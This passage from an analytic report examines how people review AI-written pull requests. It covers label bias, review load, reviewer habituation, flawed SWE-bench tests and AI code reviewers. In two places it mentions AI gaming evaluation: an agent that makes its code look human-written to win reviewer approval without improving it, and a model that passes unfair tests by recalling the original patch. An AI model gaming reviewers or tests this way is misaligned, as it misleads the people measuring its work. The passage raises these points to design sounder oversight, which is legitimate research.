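Of the reviewers, 64.9% trusted AI-written pull requests less at the outset, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. For AI-written code, they relied less on test coverage and gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves.

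*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar survey about changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks. For all eight types of change, respondents were less willing to accept without further explanation an AI-written change than a human-written one. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39.

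Both surveys probably overstate the effect of authorship. Each asked about human-written code first and AI-written code second, so respondents could see the comparison and may have felt they ought to answer differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also mentioned additional human explanation in its question about AI, and it treats the gaps as upper bounds. Respondents may also have pictured different code in each case. Someone who has mostly seen large, careless pull requests from agents could reasonably ask for more evidence without being biased against the AI label.

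People also seem poor at reporting what influences them. In an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues, cited by Butler and colleagues, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% said they had. Many of Khojah's participants said they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change.

In records of real reviews, human reviewers go through more rounds of comments on AI-generated code, as an earlier section reported. This fits the stricter standards reported in the surveys, but it would also happen if the code had more problems.

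Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found milder reactions than the surveys would suggest. They used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on pull requests by agents and by humans in popular Python repositories from AIDev. Comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than those on humans' and were more often neutral or joyful. They also contained more sadness, which fits poorly with the paper's summary that reviewers were more neutral or positive.

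The same researchers measured how closely new functions resembled those already in the repository. Such duplication was the fault in the sixty-line patch from the averaging example. The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the human average of 0.153. The researchers suggest that the agents' code looks plausible enough for reviewers to relax and overlook the duplication.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The duplication scores cover 617 pull requests in a single repository, crewAI, while the data on emotions covers all 3,858 pull requests in the sample, so the researchers didn't show that reviewers reacted mildly to the duplicated code itself. Each pull request also gets the score of its most duplicative new function, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score. Reviewers can also reject code in a calm comment. They may see no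 point in getting angry with a program, and many of their comments to agents are instructions.

The surveys and the records cannot show how labeling code as AI-written affects reviewers' verdicts, because no one reviewed code in the surveys, and the agents' code in the records differs from the human code in many ways besides the label.

### Choosing between a blind panel and a realistic one

A researcher comparing the quality of agents' code with that of human code should hide from reviewers which code an AI wrote. A team predicting how many of an agent's pull requests its own maintainers will merge should label the pull requests as AI-written, because the maintainers will see that label at work. Such a prediction may not hold for long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label in a codebase where nearly every change has one.

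Blinding works only if reviewers can't tell whether an AI wrote the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that Tang and colleagues' participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help, but they saw only short fragments. A whole pull request gives reviewers more clues, including a description, comments and tests, and a maintainer who has read fifty patches by one agent will probably recognise its style.

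A panel that hides authorship can measure how often reviewers recognise it anyway by asking them to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each patch. Suppose AI wrote half of the patches and reviewers guess correctly 75% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so if reviewers either recognise the author or guess at random, they recognised the author of half the patches and guessed correctly on half of the rest. The panel should ask only after all the verdicts are in, because asking earlier would make reviewers think about authorship while they review.

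Clues that reveal an AI wrote the code could do more harm if a developer uses the reviewers' verdicts for training. If reviewers distrust AI-written code and can partly recognise it, an agent can earn a higher reward by making its code look human-written without improving it.

### Randomising the label

A panel can measure how the label affects its own reviewers instead of choosing one condition. Alebachew and Brown proposed an experiment that randomly assigns authorship labels to pull requests. The researchers would explain its purpose to the reviewers only afterwards, and then ask for consent to use the data. This gives a clean comparison, but many of the labels would be false, and maintainers who volunteer for a panel might resent being deceived.

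A panel can avoid false labels by telling reviewers at the start that AI agents wrote some of the patches and that only some of those will be labelled as AI-written. An unlabelled patch could then come from a human or an agent, as in METR's panel. Each agent-written patch goes to two reviewers, one of whom is randomly chosen to see the label. Each reviewer sees the label on about half of the agent-written patches they receive, so a strict reviewer affects the results with and without the label about equally.

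The researcher should include some agent patches with seeded defects and others that outside experts have examined closely and found good. The researcher can then compare acceptance rates for good and flawed patches, with and without a label saying that an AI wrote them. If the label lowers acceptance only for flawed patches, reviewers are checking more closely and showing the label makes sense. If it lowers acceptance only for good patches, reviewers are being unfair to the agent. If it raises acceptance of flawed patches, that is a sign of automation bias, especially if reviewers also spend less time on them.

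The label should have the same wording and position as labels in the project's real pull requests. Butler and colleagues disclosed AI use in a sentence in the commit message, and they note that reviewers may react differently to the standard co-author line that Claude Code and other agents now add. The researcher should also record whether each reviewer uses AI, since the penalty in China came from reviewers who didn't use it. At the end, the researcher should ask reviewers whether they noticed the label.

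The main obstacle is the number of reviews needed. If two reviewers disagree on about a quarter of patches, the panel needs around 190 patches, or 380 reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of ten percentage points. METR's whole panel produced 343 reviews. If only 40 of the patches are flawed, the panel can reliably detect only changes in false acceptance of about 20 points or more.

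## Keeping the standard steady as the volume of AI-written code grows

Reviewers with twice as many changes to read may keep giving the same verdicts but check less before giving them. On a quiet day, a maintainer might approve a diff after spending half an hour on it and finding nothing wrong, but with thirty pull requests waiting, the same maintainer might approve it because the tests passed and the description sounded sensible. Both approvals look the same in the record and in any benchmark or training set built from it.

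METR paid its maintainers by the hour to read every patch, which protected them from most of the pressure created by the growing volume of code. Maintainers doing their normal work don't have that protection, and a paid panel can lose it too if researchers want it to judge patches from every new model.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

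The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% before the target to 68% after it, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes a written comment. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of all pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

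Among merged pull requests alone, substantive review fell from about 48% to about 21%. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the 48% was a peak from before the target.

Lower coverage doesn't mean that reviewers did less. Suppose a company's volume doubles from 100 changes to 200 while the share with a thorough review falls from 48% to 21%. The number of thorough reviews goes from 48 to 42, so reviewers are doing nearly as much careful work as before. The company's volume actually tripled. Applying its rounded shares to every 100 pull requests at the start gives:

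| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Substantive reviews rose by about two thirds, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person did only about 10% more. In the study's own count, the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Human capacity for careful review had barely changed, and most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review at all.

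Even if a researcher kept only the changes that a human reviewed, the data would still come from lighter review than before. In the table, 39 of the 89 human-reviewed changes at the start (44%) had a comment, compared with 65 of 211 at the end (31%).

A reviewer can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, though. By 2026, AI reviewers had commented on most pull requests, and a human who agreed with those comments had less to add. The fall in written comments therefore probably overstates the fall in attention, but nobody can tell from the records by how much.

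Waiting times show the strain more directly. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit to merge. Among merged changes that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the volume rose, at least 114 hours at the peak, and still at least 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. The company had sped up merging overall by letting more changes skip substantive review. The changes that still received one may also have been harder, which would keep their waiting times long even if reviewers worked as fast as before.

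### Were the skipped reviews needed?

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. If reviewers had been catching many serious bugs, less review should have let more of them through and led to more reverts. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change labelled as AI-written than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were doing more work overall, not that the AI-written code had more bugs.

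The reviews the company skipped may well have been unnecessary. Its engineers may have known which changes were safe, and the AI reviewers may have caught what a hurried human would have. Many changes at any company are routine, and a human who approves one in thirty seconds adds little protection.

The other reading is that counting reverts and quick fixes misses the harm. Beller and colleagues found that most changes made during review keep the code easy to maintain. If reviewers stop asking for those changes, nothing breaks that week, but the code becomes harder to work on, perhaps a year later. Security flaws can also stay hidden for years, and the company's volume rose most steeply in the last few months of the study, so some of the harm may not have appeared before it ended.

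The share of pull requests that are reverts can also stay flat or fall while the number of reverts grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times after developers adopted AI, but all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so the share fell. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

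The biggest weakness is that neither measure compares changes that people reviewed with changes they didn't review. The test of later fixes compares AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month. After the target, those two groups were about equally likely to get a human review, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of what the review contributed.

He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But I don't think the results show that the skipped reviews were unnecessary.

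A company could estimate how often unreviewed changes are faulty by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes that would normally skip review, before they are merged. If reviewers found a fault worth blocking in 6 out of 300, the estimated rate would be 2%, or about 20 in every 1,000 changes, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Whether the company should accept that rate depends on what the faults are, which reviewers would also learn from the sample.

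### What reviewers say about the load

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a great deal. They then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Not everyone saw every question, and the comparisons with the time before AI-assisted coding come from a few hundred people each:

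| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

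Fifty-six percent of respondents found code review more mentally draining than before, and 24% disagreed. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But respondents also reported that some things had improved, which suggests the answers weren't just a general protest.

The last two rows seem to conflict, since descriptions have improved but authors are less able to explain their code. This is probably because an AI can write a clear description of a change that the author never understood. A good description used to be some evidence that a person had thought the change through, and reviewers may still treat it that way. Some interviewees said they now spend more time working out whether the author intended a change. One reviewer said that an author's good track record no longer justified a lighter review, since nobody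 could tell how closely the author had looked at the code.

Pressure to approve had several sources. Some authors wanted to be unblocked, and one interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Some managers assumed that faster coding meant faster delivery, and another interviewee mentioned an expectation to merge three pull requests a week.

Two survey papers from October 2026 support the same conclusion, but they count as only one piece of evidence because they evidently describe the same respondents. The paper by Rahman and colleagues and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* have the same four authors, and both report 239 valid responses from 31 countries. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. When asked how communication had changed, 38% of those who gave a substantive answer described having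 to reconstruct missing intent or context.

Many of these reviewers now decide whether a change is worth reviewing before they read it properly. About 65% said that a vague or generic AI-written description makes them postpone or skip a review, and 51% said the same of very large changes that the author hasn't broken up. This is a sensible way to protect their time, but it means that some changes in the merge record stay open or get closed without anyone judging the code.

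AI reviewers haven't clearly reduced human reviewers' workload. Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to look for help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers' workload rose by about 14% after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, and that they handled more pull requests from both people and bots. A tool that speeds up each review can still leave maintainers busier if it attracts more contributions.

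More AI-written code doesn't always lead to less human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests on GitHub without a human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. However, agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

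### Projects that limit what they receive

Some open-source projects have responded by reducing the number of changes that reach a reviewer. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 announcements, policies, essays and discussions from the year to October 2026 and found that projects most often reported restricting contributions.

Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. According to the commit that introduced the policy, the effort of writing a contribution used to discourage careless ones, and agents have removed that obstacle. Ladybird, a web browser project, takes code only from its own maintainers. OpenAI accepts no outside code in the repository for its Codex agent.

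Other projects restrict AI use without banning it. The project behind the Rust programming language requires contributors to disclose code generated by a language model and to arrange the change in advance, and accepts such code only for non-critical work. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, bans agents that act without human approval. GitHub now lets any project cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, or turn pull requests off.

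These policies are still far from universal. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

A restriction on who can submit code can change a project's acceptance rate without changing how its reviewers judge code. Suppose a project receives 50 pull requests from known contributors and accepts 80% of them, and receives 50 from strangers and accepts 20%. Its overall acceptance rate is 50%. If it adopts a vouching rule that keeps out the strangers, the rate rises to 80% even though the reviewers' standards are the same. A researcher comparing agents' merge rates across years should therefore note when each project changed its rules, or compare only contributors who were allowed to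 submit throughout.

Treude and Baltes point out two further problems with the record. Some teams now review code inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request, so a study would count the change as unreviewed. Projects that turn off pull requests disappear from later samples, and if the most overloaded projects are the most likely to do this, the remaining ones will make review look healthier than it is.

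### Reviewers who approve more over time

A reviewer's standards can shift even when the rules and the workload stay the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift in the AIDev data from January to July 2025. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests (11,429 reviews in total).

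Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with people looking less carefully at the next change after approving many acceptable ones. A comparison with human-written code gives this some support, because the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. In the same repositories, and among reviewers who handled both kinds of code, approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

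But the agents also received updates during those months, and the study didn't measure whether their code improved. If it did, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because it gives reviewers less to comment on.

The study's approval rate adds to the uncertainty because it measures the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can have several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If the agent's next change needs only one comment before approval, the share is one in two. The approval rate has gone up, although the reviewer approved both changes and may have been equally strict with each.

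A researcher needs changes of known quality to tell whether reviewers are approving more code out of habit or because the code has improved. If reviewers accept a larger share of the flawed patches than they did six months ago, they have become less careful, whether or not the agents have improved.

Monitoring only the wording of reviewers' comments can miss a change in how often they approve. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for signs of boredom in comments by the same 400 people. Approval again rose gradually, but four measures of the comments, including vocabulary variety and technical detail, showed no steady decline. The average comment was also as long at the end as at the beginning.

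### Long sessions and large changes

Reviewers now face larger changes as well as more of them. At the company He and colleagues studied, lines changed per developer per month increased about 2.4-fold, from roughly 5,200 to 12,500, a larger increase than in pull requests.

Some of the evidence that bugs are harder to find in larger changes is old. The Chromium OS records, which linked missed vulnerabilities to changes spread over many directories and to shorter reviews, end in 2019. They also can't show that longer reviews catch more vulnerabilities, because a reviewer who finds one will spend longer discussing it.

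In the newest relevant experiment, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that people accept more incorrect revisions of complex code. They tested complexity rather than length, and each participant made a single decision, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of tiredness.

On tiredness, Yu and colleagues refer to Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, which showed that people miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. Those experiments didn't involve reading code. Reviewing code takes more thought than watching a display, which might keep attention up or wear it out sooner. Because the evidence is so limited, a panel should measure how its own reviewers' performance changes over a session.

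### Running a panel that stays the same

The simplest protection is a daily cap on each person's reviewing time. If four reviewers split 300 patches at about 20 minutes each, they have 100 hours of work, or 25 hours per person. With a cap of 90 minutes a day, they need 17 working days. The researcher could finish in four days by asking for six or seven hours a day, but the verdicts from the last hours might be much less reliable. The 90-minute figure is a guess, and the checks below will show whether it should be shorter. The cap should limit hours rather than patches, because ten small fixes may take less effort than one change spread over twenty files.

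Reviewers should see patches in random order. If one model's patches always come last, the reviewers will be tired when they judge them, and no later correction can separate the effect of fatigue from the quality of the patches.

The researcher should record how long each review takes, using a timer that the reviewer can pause. GitHub timestamps are no substitute because they include the time a change spends waiting for review. In the study of 400 reviewers, comments fell while the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most likely because changes waited longer in a queue. Faster reviewing isn't always worse, since someone who has already judged four patches for the same issue needs less time to understand the fifth. But a sharp drop in review time is a reason to check the verdicts, especially if long and short patches start taking equally long.

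Repeating some patches late in a session directly tests whether a reviewer's verdicts stay consistent. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 patches again several weeks later, near the end of a session, and changes 12 refusals to acceptances and 4 acceptances to refusals. Acceptance has risen by 8 patches in 40, or 20 percentage points. This looks like growing leniency, because ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many changes in each direction. But a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so one reviewer's 40 repeats aren't quite enough to be sure.

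Those repeats also don't show whether the reviewer was tired or had become more lenient over the weeks. The researcher can tell by putting half of the repeats at the start of a session and the rest late in one. If the reviewer accepts more code only in the late repeats, the sessions are too long. If the reviewer accepts more in both, the reviewer has become more lenient.

The acceptance rate for agents' patches isn't enough to detect such a change, because it also rises when the agents improve. Each wave of work should therefore include some golden patches and some with seeded defects, all new to the reviewer. In this invented example, 40% of the agent's patches are good throughout, but the panel becomes more lenient:

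| | First wave | Last wave |
|---|---|---|
| Golden patches accepted | 68% | 75% |
| Flawed patches accepted | 10% | 35% |
| Agent's patches accepted | 33% | 51% |
| Estimated share of good patches, using the first wave's error rates | 40% | 71% |
| Estimated share of good patches, using each wave's own error rates | 40% | 40% |

With the old error rates, the agent appears to have improved by 31 points when it has not improved. This example assumes that every golden patch is good. If the panel's verdicts were used as training data, those from the last wave would also reward far more bad code than those from the first, since 21 of every 51 accepted patches would be flawed, compared with 6 of every 33.

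Measuring the rates separately in every wave takes a lot of patches. With 20 golden patches per wave, acceptance would have to change by about 30 percentage points between two waves to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Comparing the first half of the study with the second, or fitting a trend through all the waves, is usually better. Even then, much uncertainty can remain. METR's own check, for example, couldn't rule out a drift of several points per wave.

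Yu and colleagues suggest checking long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. How long a run should cause concern depends on the reviewer's usual approval rate. Someone who approves 80% of patches will approve any given ten in a row about 11% of the time by chance, while someone who approves 30% almost never will. They also suggest rotating reviewers, which spreads the load, but if the new reviewers are stricter, the change can look like drift in the standard. New and old reviewers should judge some of the same patches so that the researcher can tell drift from a change of reviewers.

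They also suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside data on later defects. That could work well for a team, which can learn from the defects. On a panel, it is safer to withhold the figures until the end, because a reviewer who learns they have become lenient may start refusing more patches just to lower their approval rate.

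## Checking human verdicts against tests and AI reviewers

A panel whose standards stay the same for a year can still be wrong about a particular patch, so researchers can compare its verdict with test results and an AI reviewer's opinion. The easiest way to settle disagreements among the three is to decide in advance which one counts, but then errors in that verdict look like errors in the others. SWE-bench Verified uses the test results, and METR's study used the maintainers' verdict for every patch they read.

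When a human verdict conflicts with a test result or an AI review, which one to trust should depend on what the dispute is about. Anyone can check whether code works by running it, but that won't show whether a project wants sixty lines that duplicate a helper.

### Tests that reject correct code

The best argument for tests is that anyone can repeat them and they expose faults readers overlook. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, with a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. An AI judge that read the patch without running it gave it 94% of the available marks. METR's maintainers also rarely overruled a failed test. They accepted a failing patch for only one issue in 27.

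OpenAI nevertheless found many tests that reject correct code. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the implementation that the task description didn't specify.
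- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request to show type information in diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a patch that draws the right diagrams but has no function of that name fails as soon as the tests load. In a task from SymPy, an algebra library, the tests cover all three issues fixed by the original pull request, but the agent is given the description of only one.

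OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. This selection also explains part of the contrast with METR's one issue in 27. In addition, OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether maintainers would accept a particular patch that had failed. The answers can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

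The audit also reflects poorly on human screening, which missed at least 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems to remove flaws of this kind.

A model may pass an unfair test only because it remembers the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the issue doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

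OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken according to their labels. The engineers first formed their own opinions but could read the AI's analysis before choosing a label, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

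Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because the other 445 tasks didn't get the same review.

Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Models also appear to pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, but if 30% of tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%. At least ten percentage points must then come from broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

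### How issues written for people produce such tests

After someone opens an issue on a real project, maintainers and contributors settle the details in comments or while reviewing the pull request, and the contributor writes tests to confirm that this particular change works. A test written for that purpose can import a new helper by name because the helper exists by then.

A benchmark includes the issue from the start of the conversation and the tests from the end, but omits most of the discussion in between. In the averaging example, the original contributor could have asked the maintainers what the function should return for an empty list, but an agent that sees only the crash report has to guess.

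Gerek and colleagues found a case like this in Django, a framework for building websites. The issue describes a date form that crashes when someone enters an out-of-range year. Thirteen of fifteen agents extended the existing code for malformed dates to cover this case. None of the fifteen passed, because the test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. The agents' agreement is a good reason to read the test, but it doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because agents trained on similar data may share a mistake.

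Tests written for one patch also miss faults in other patches, because the test author had no reason to anticipate those faults. SWE-ABS, a project by other researchers, strengthened the benchmark's tests. By one count, the stronger tests reject 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%) that had passed the original ones.

### Bugs that AI reviewers catch

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried using a model to check human reviewing. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers from the same pool, who spent about fifty minutes on each example. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial faults. Reviewers who started from its critique made fewer of these false or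 trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than reviewers working unaided.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on training examples, mostly not about code, that one reviewer had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only examples where CriticGPT reported a problem.

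A newer benchmark, CRBugBench, tests far more capable reviewers on whole pull requests. Most earlier benchmarks gave an AI reviewer credit for matching human comments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, consider unfiltered human comments a poor standard. People leave trivial remarks, which the code's author sometimes accepts for social reasons, and an AI gets no credit for reporting a real bug that nobody mentioned.

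CRBugBench instead uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, half of each kind:

- For bugs found before merge, the researchers looked for review comments that pointed out a bug and that the author then addressed.
- For bugs found after merge, they started from later fixes and traced the changed lines back to the pull request that had probably introduced the fault, much as in the Chromium OS study.

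Language models did much of the filtering, including the step that reduced 8,639 sampled review threads to 865 bugs. The researchers checked 40 of the final bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

An AI reviewer gets the repository as it stood, the proposed change, and its title and description. The researchers restrict the reviewer's internet access and don't tell it that the change contains a bug. The reviewer lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges decide by majority whether any finding describes the known bug.

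| Share of known bugs caught | Found by people before merge | Found by people after merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, first comment | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, top five comments | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, top ten comments | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, top five comments | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 5, released five months after Opus 4.6, was the best of the ten models tested. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

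The AI's top five comments would have caught nearly two thirds of the bugs in the last column. That doesn't show that the AI is the better reviewer overall, because the column includes only bugs that human review had missed. The middle column has the opposite bias, since it includes only bugs that people caught, and the AI missed a fifth of them.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best AI 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because the researchers built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that human review caught and missed. The combined figure is that 50% plus the 64.2% of the other half that AI caught. If a project's reviewers caught 80% of its bugs, the same calculation would give about 93%. The researchers found roughly equal numbers of both kinds while collecting bugs, but those counts depend on their filters and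 on which bugs somebody later reported.

### Which bugs AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs. They also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and usability bugs. Their odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix as when it added a feature. In Chromium OS, by contrast, human reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability in a bug fix. The two studies cover different kinds of bug, but human review may add the most to AI review on bug fixes.

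Across the runs analysed, the AI opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time but correctly described the bug only 56.2% of the time. Running code accounted for only about 8% of its steps. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition after reading a code comment and a description that both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

The models' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a further 800 tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have learned about the open-source projects, and perhaps some of the fixes, during training. A company should therefore test an AI reviewer on its own past bugs before relying on a public score.

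Every task in the benchmark contains a known bug, so these results don't measure how often an AI reviewer would object to a sound change. On the 500 tasks with bugs found after merge, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 3,400 comments and found about 340 of the known bugs. The benchmark does not score roughly 3,000 of these comments. Some may describe real bugs that nobody has reported, and others may be wrong.

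Recall on known bugs also doesn't measure how well people or AI would detect bugs that nobody has found yet. Those bugs could be harder for both, just as the bugs that people missed in review were harder for the AI than the ones people caught.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and their own recheck. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort levels and could run code.

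At high effort, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). No other setting accepted fewer wrong patches, and Haiku at low effort accepted 43 (78%). If one in six patches that pass the original tests is wrong, keeping only the patches that Opus accepts at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% to about 91%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as wrong. A language model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for 6 of the 55 patches and did not require it for 32. The rest were unclear or had no failing test. Opus at high effort accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Many of its apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable decisions, though six patches are too few to estimate how well it does when the requirement is clear.

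Reviewers often seem to have noticed the defect in a wrong patch but accepted it anyway. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect. Of the 27 that rejected a correct patch, 18 pointed to a real defect that is also in the project's own fix. Language models classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers to approve code, though the results don't make a strong case for that practice.

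### Judging an AI judge by imperfect labels

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If the people's labels contain errors, a disagreement doesn't show whether the person or the judge was wrong, so these errors limit the score that even a perfect judge can achieve. Rechecking only the disagreements can only move labels towards the AI's verdict, a bias medical researchers call discrepant analysis.

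Suppose people label 1,000 patches and get 150 wrong, while the AI gets 100 wrong. For the next table, we assume that the recheck always finds the right answer.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Only the people wrong | 135 | 90 |
| Only the AI wrong | 85 | 40 |
| Disagreements to recheck | 220 | 130 |
| AI's apparent accuracy after the recheck | 91.5% | 96% |

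The AI is right on 90% of patches in both columns. When its mistakes overlap with human mistakes, rechecking only the disagreements misses most of them, and the AI looks far more accurate than it is. Overlap is likely if the AI was trained on human verdicts or if the same description misled both the AI and the people. Any benchmark with AI graders, including FrontierCode, therefore needs to check some of the cases where graders and people agree.

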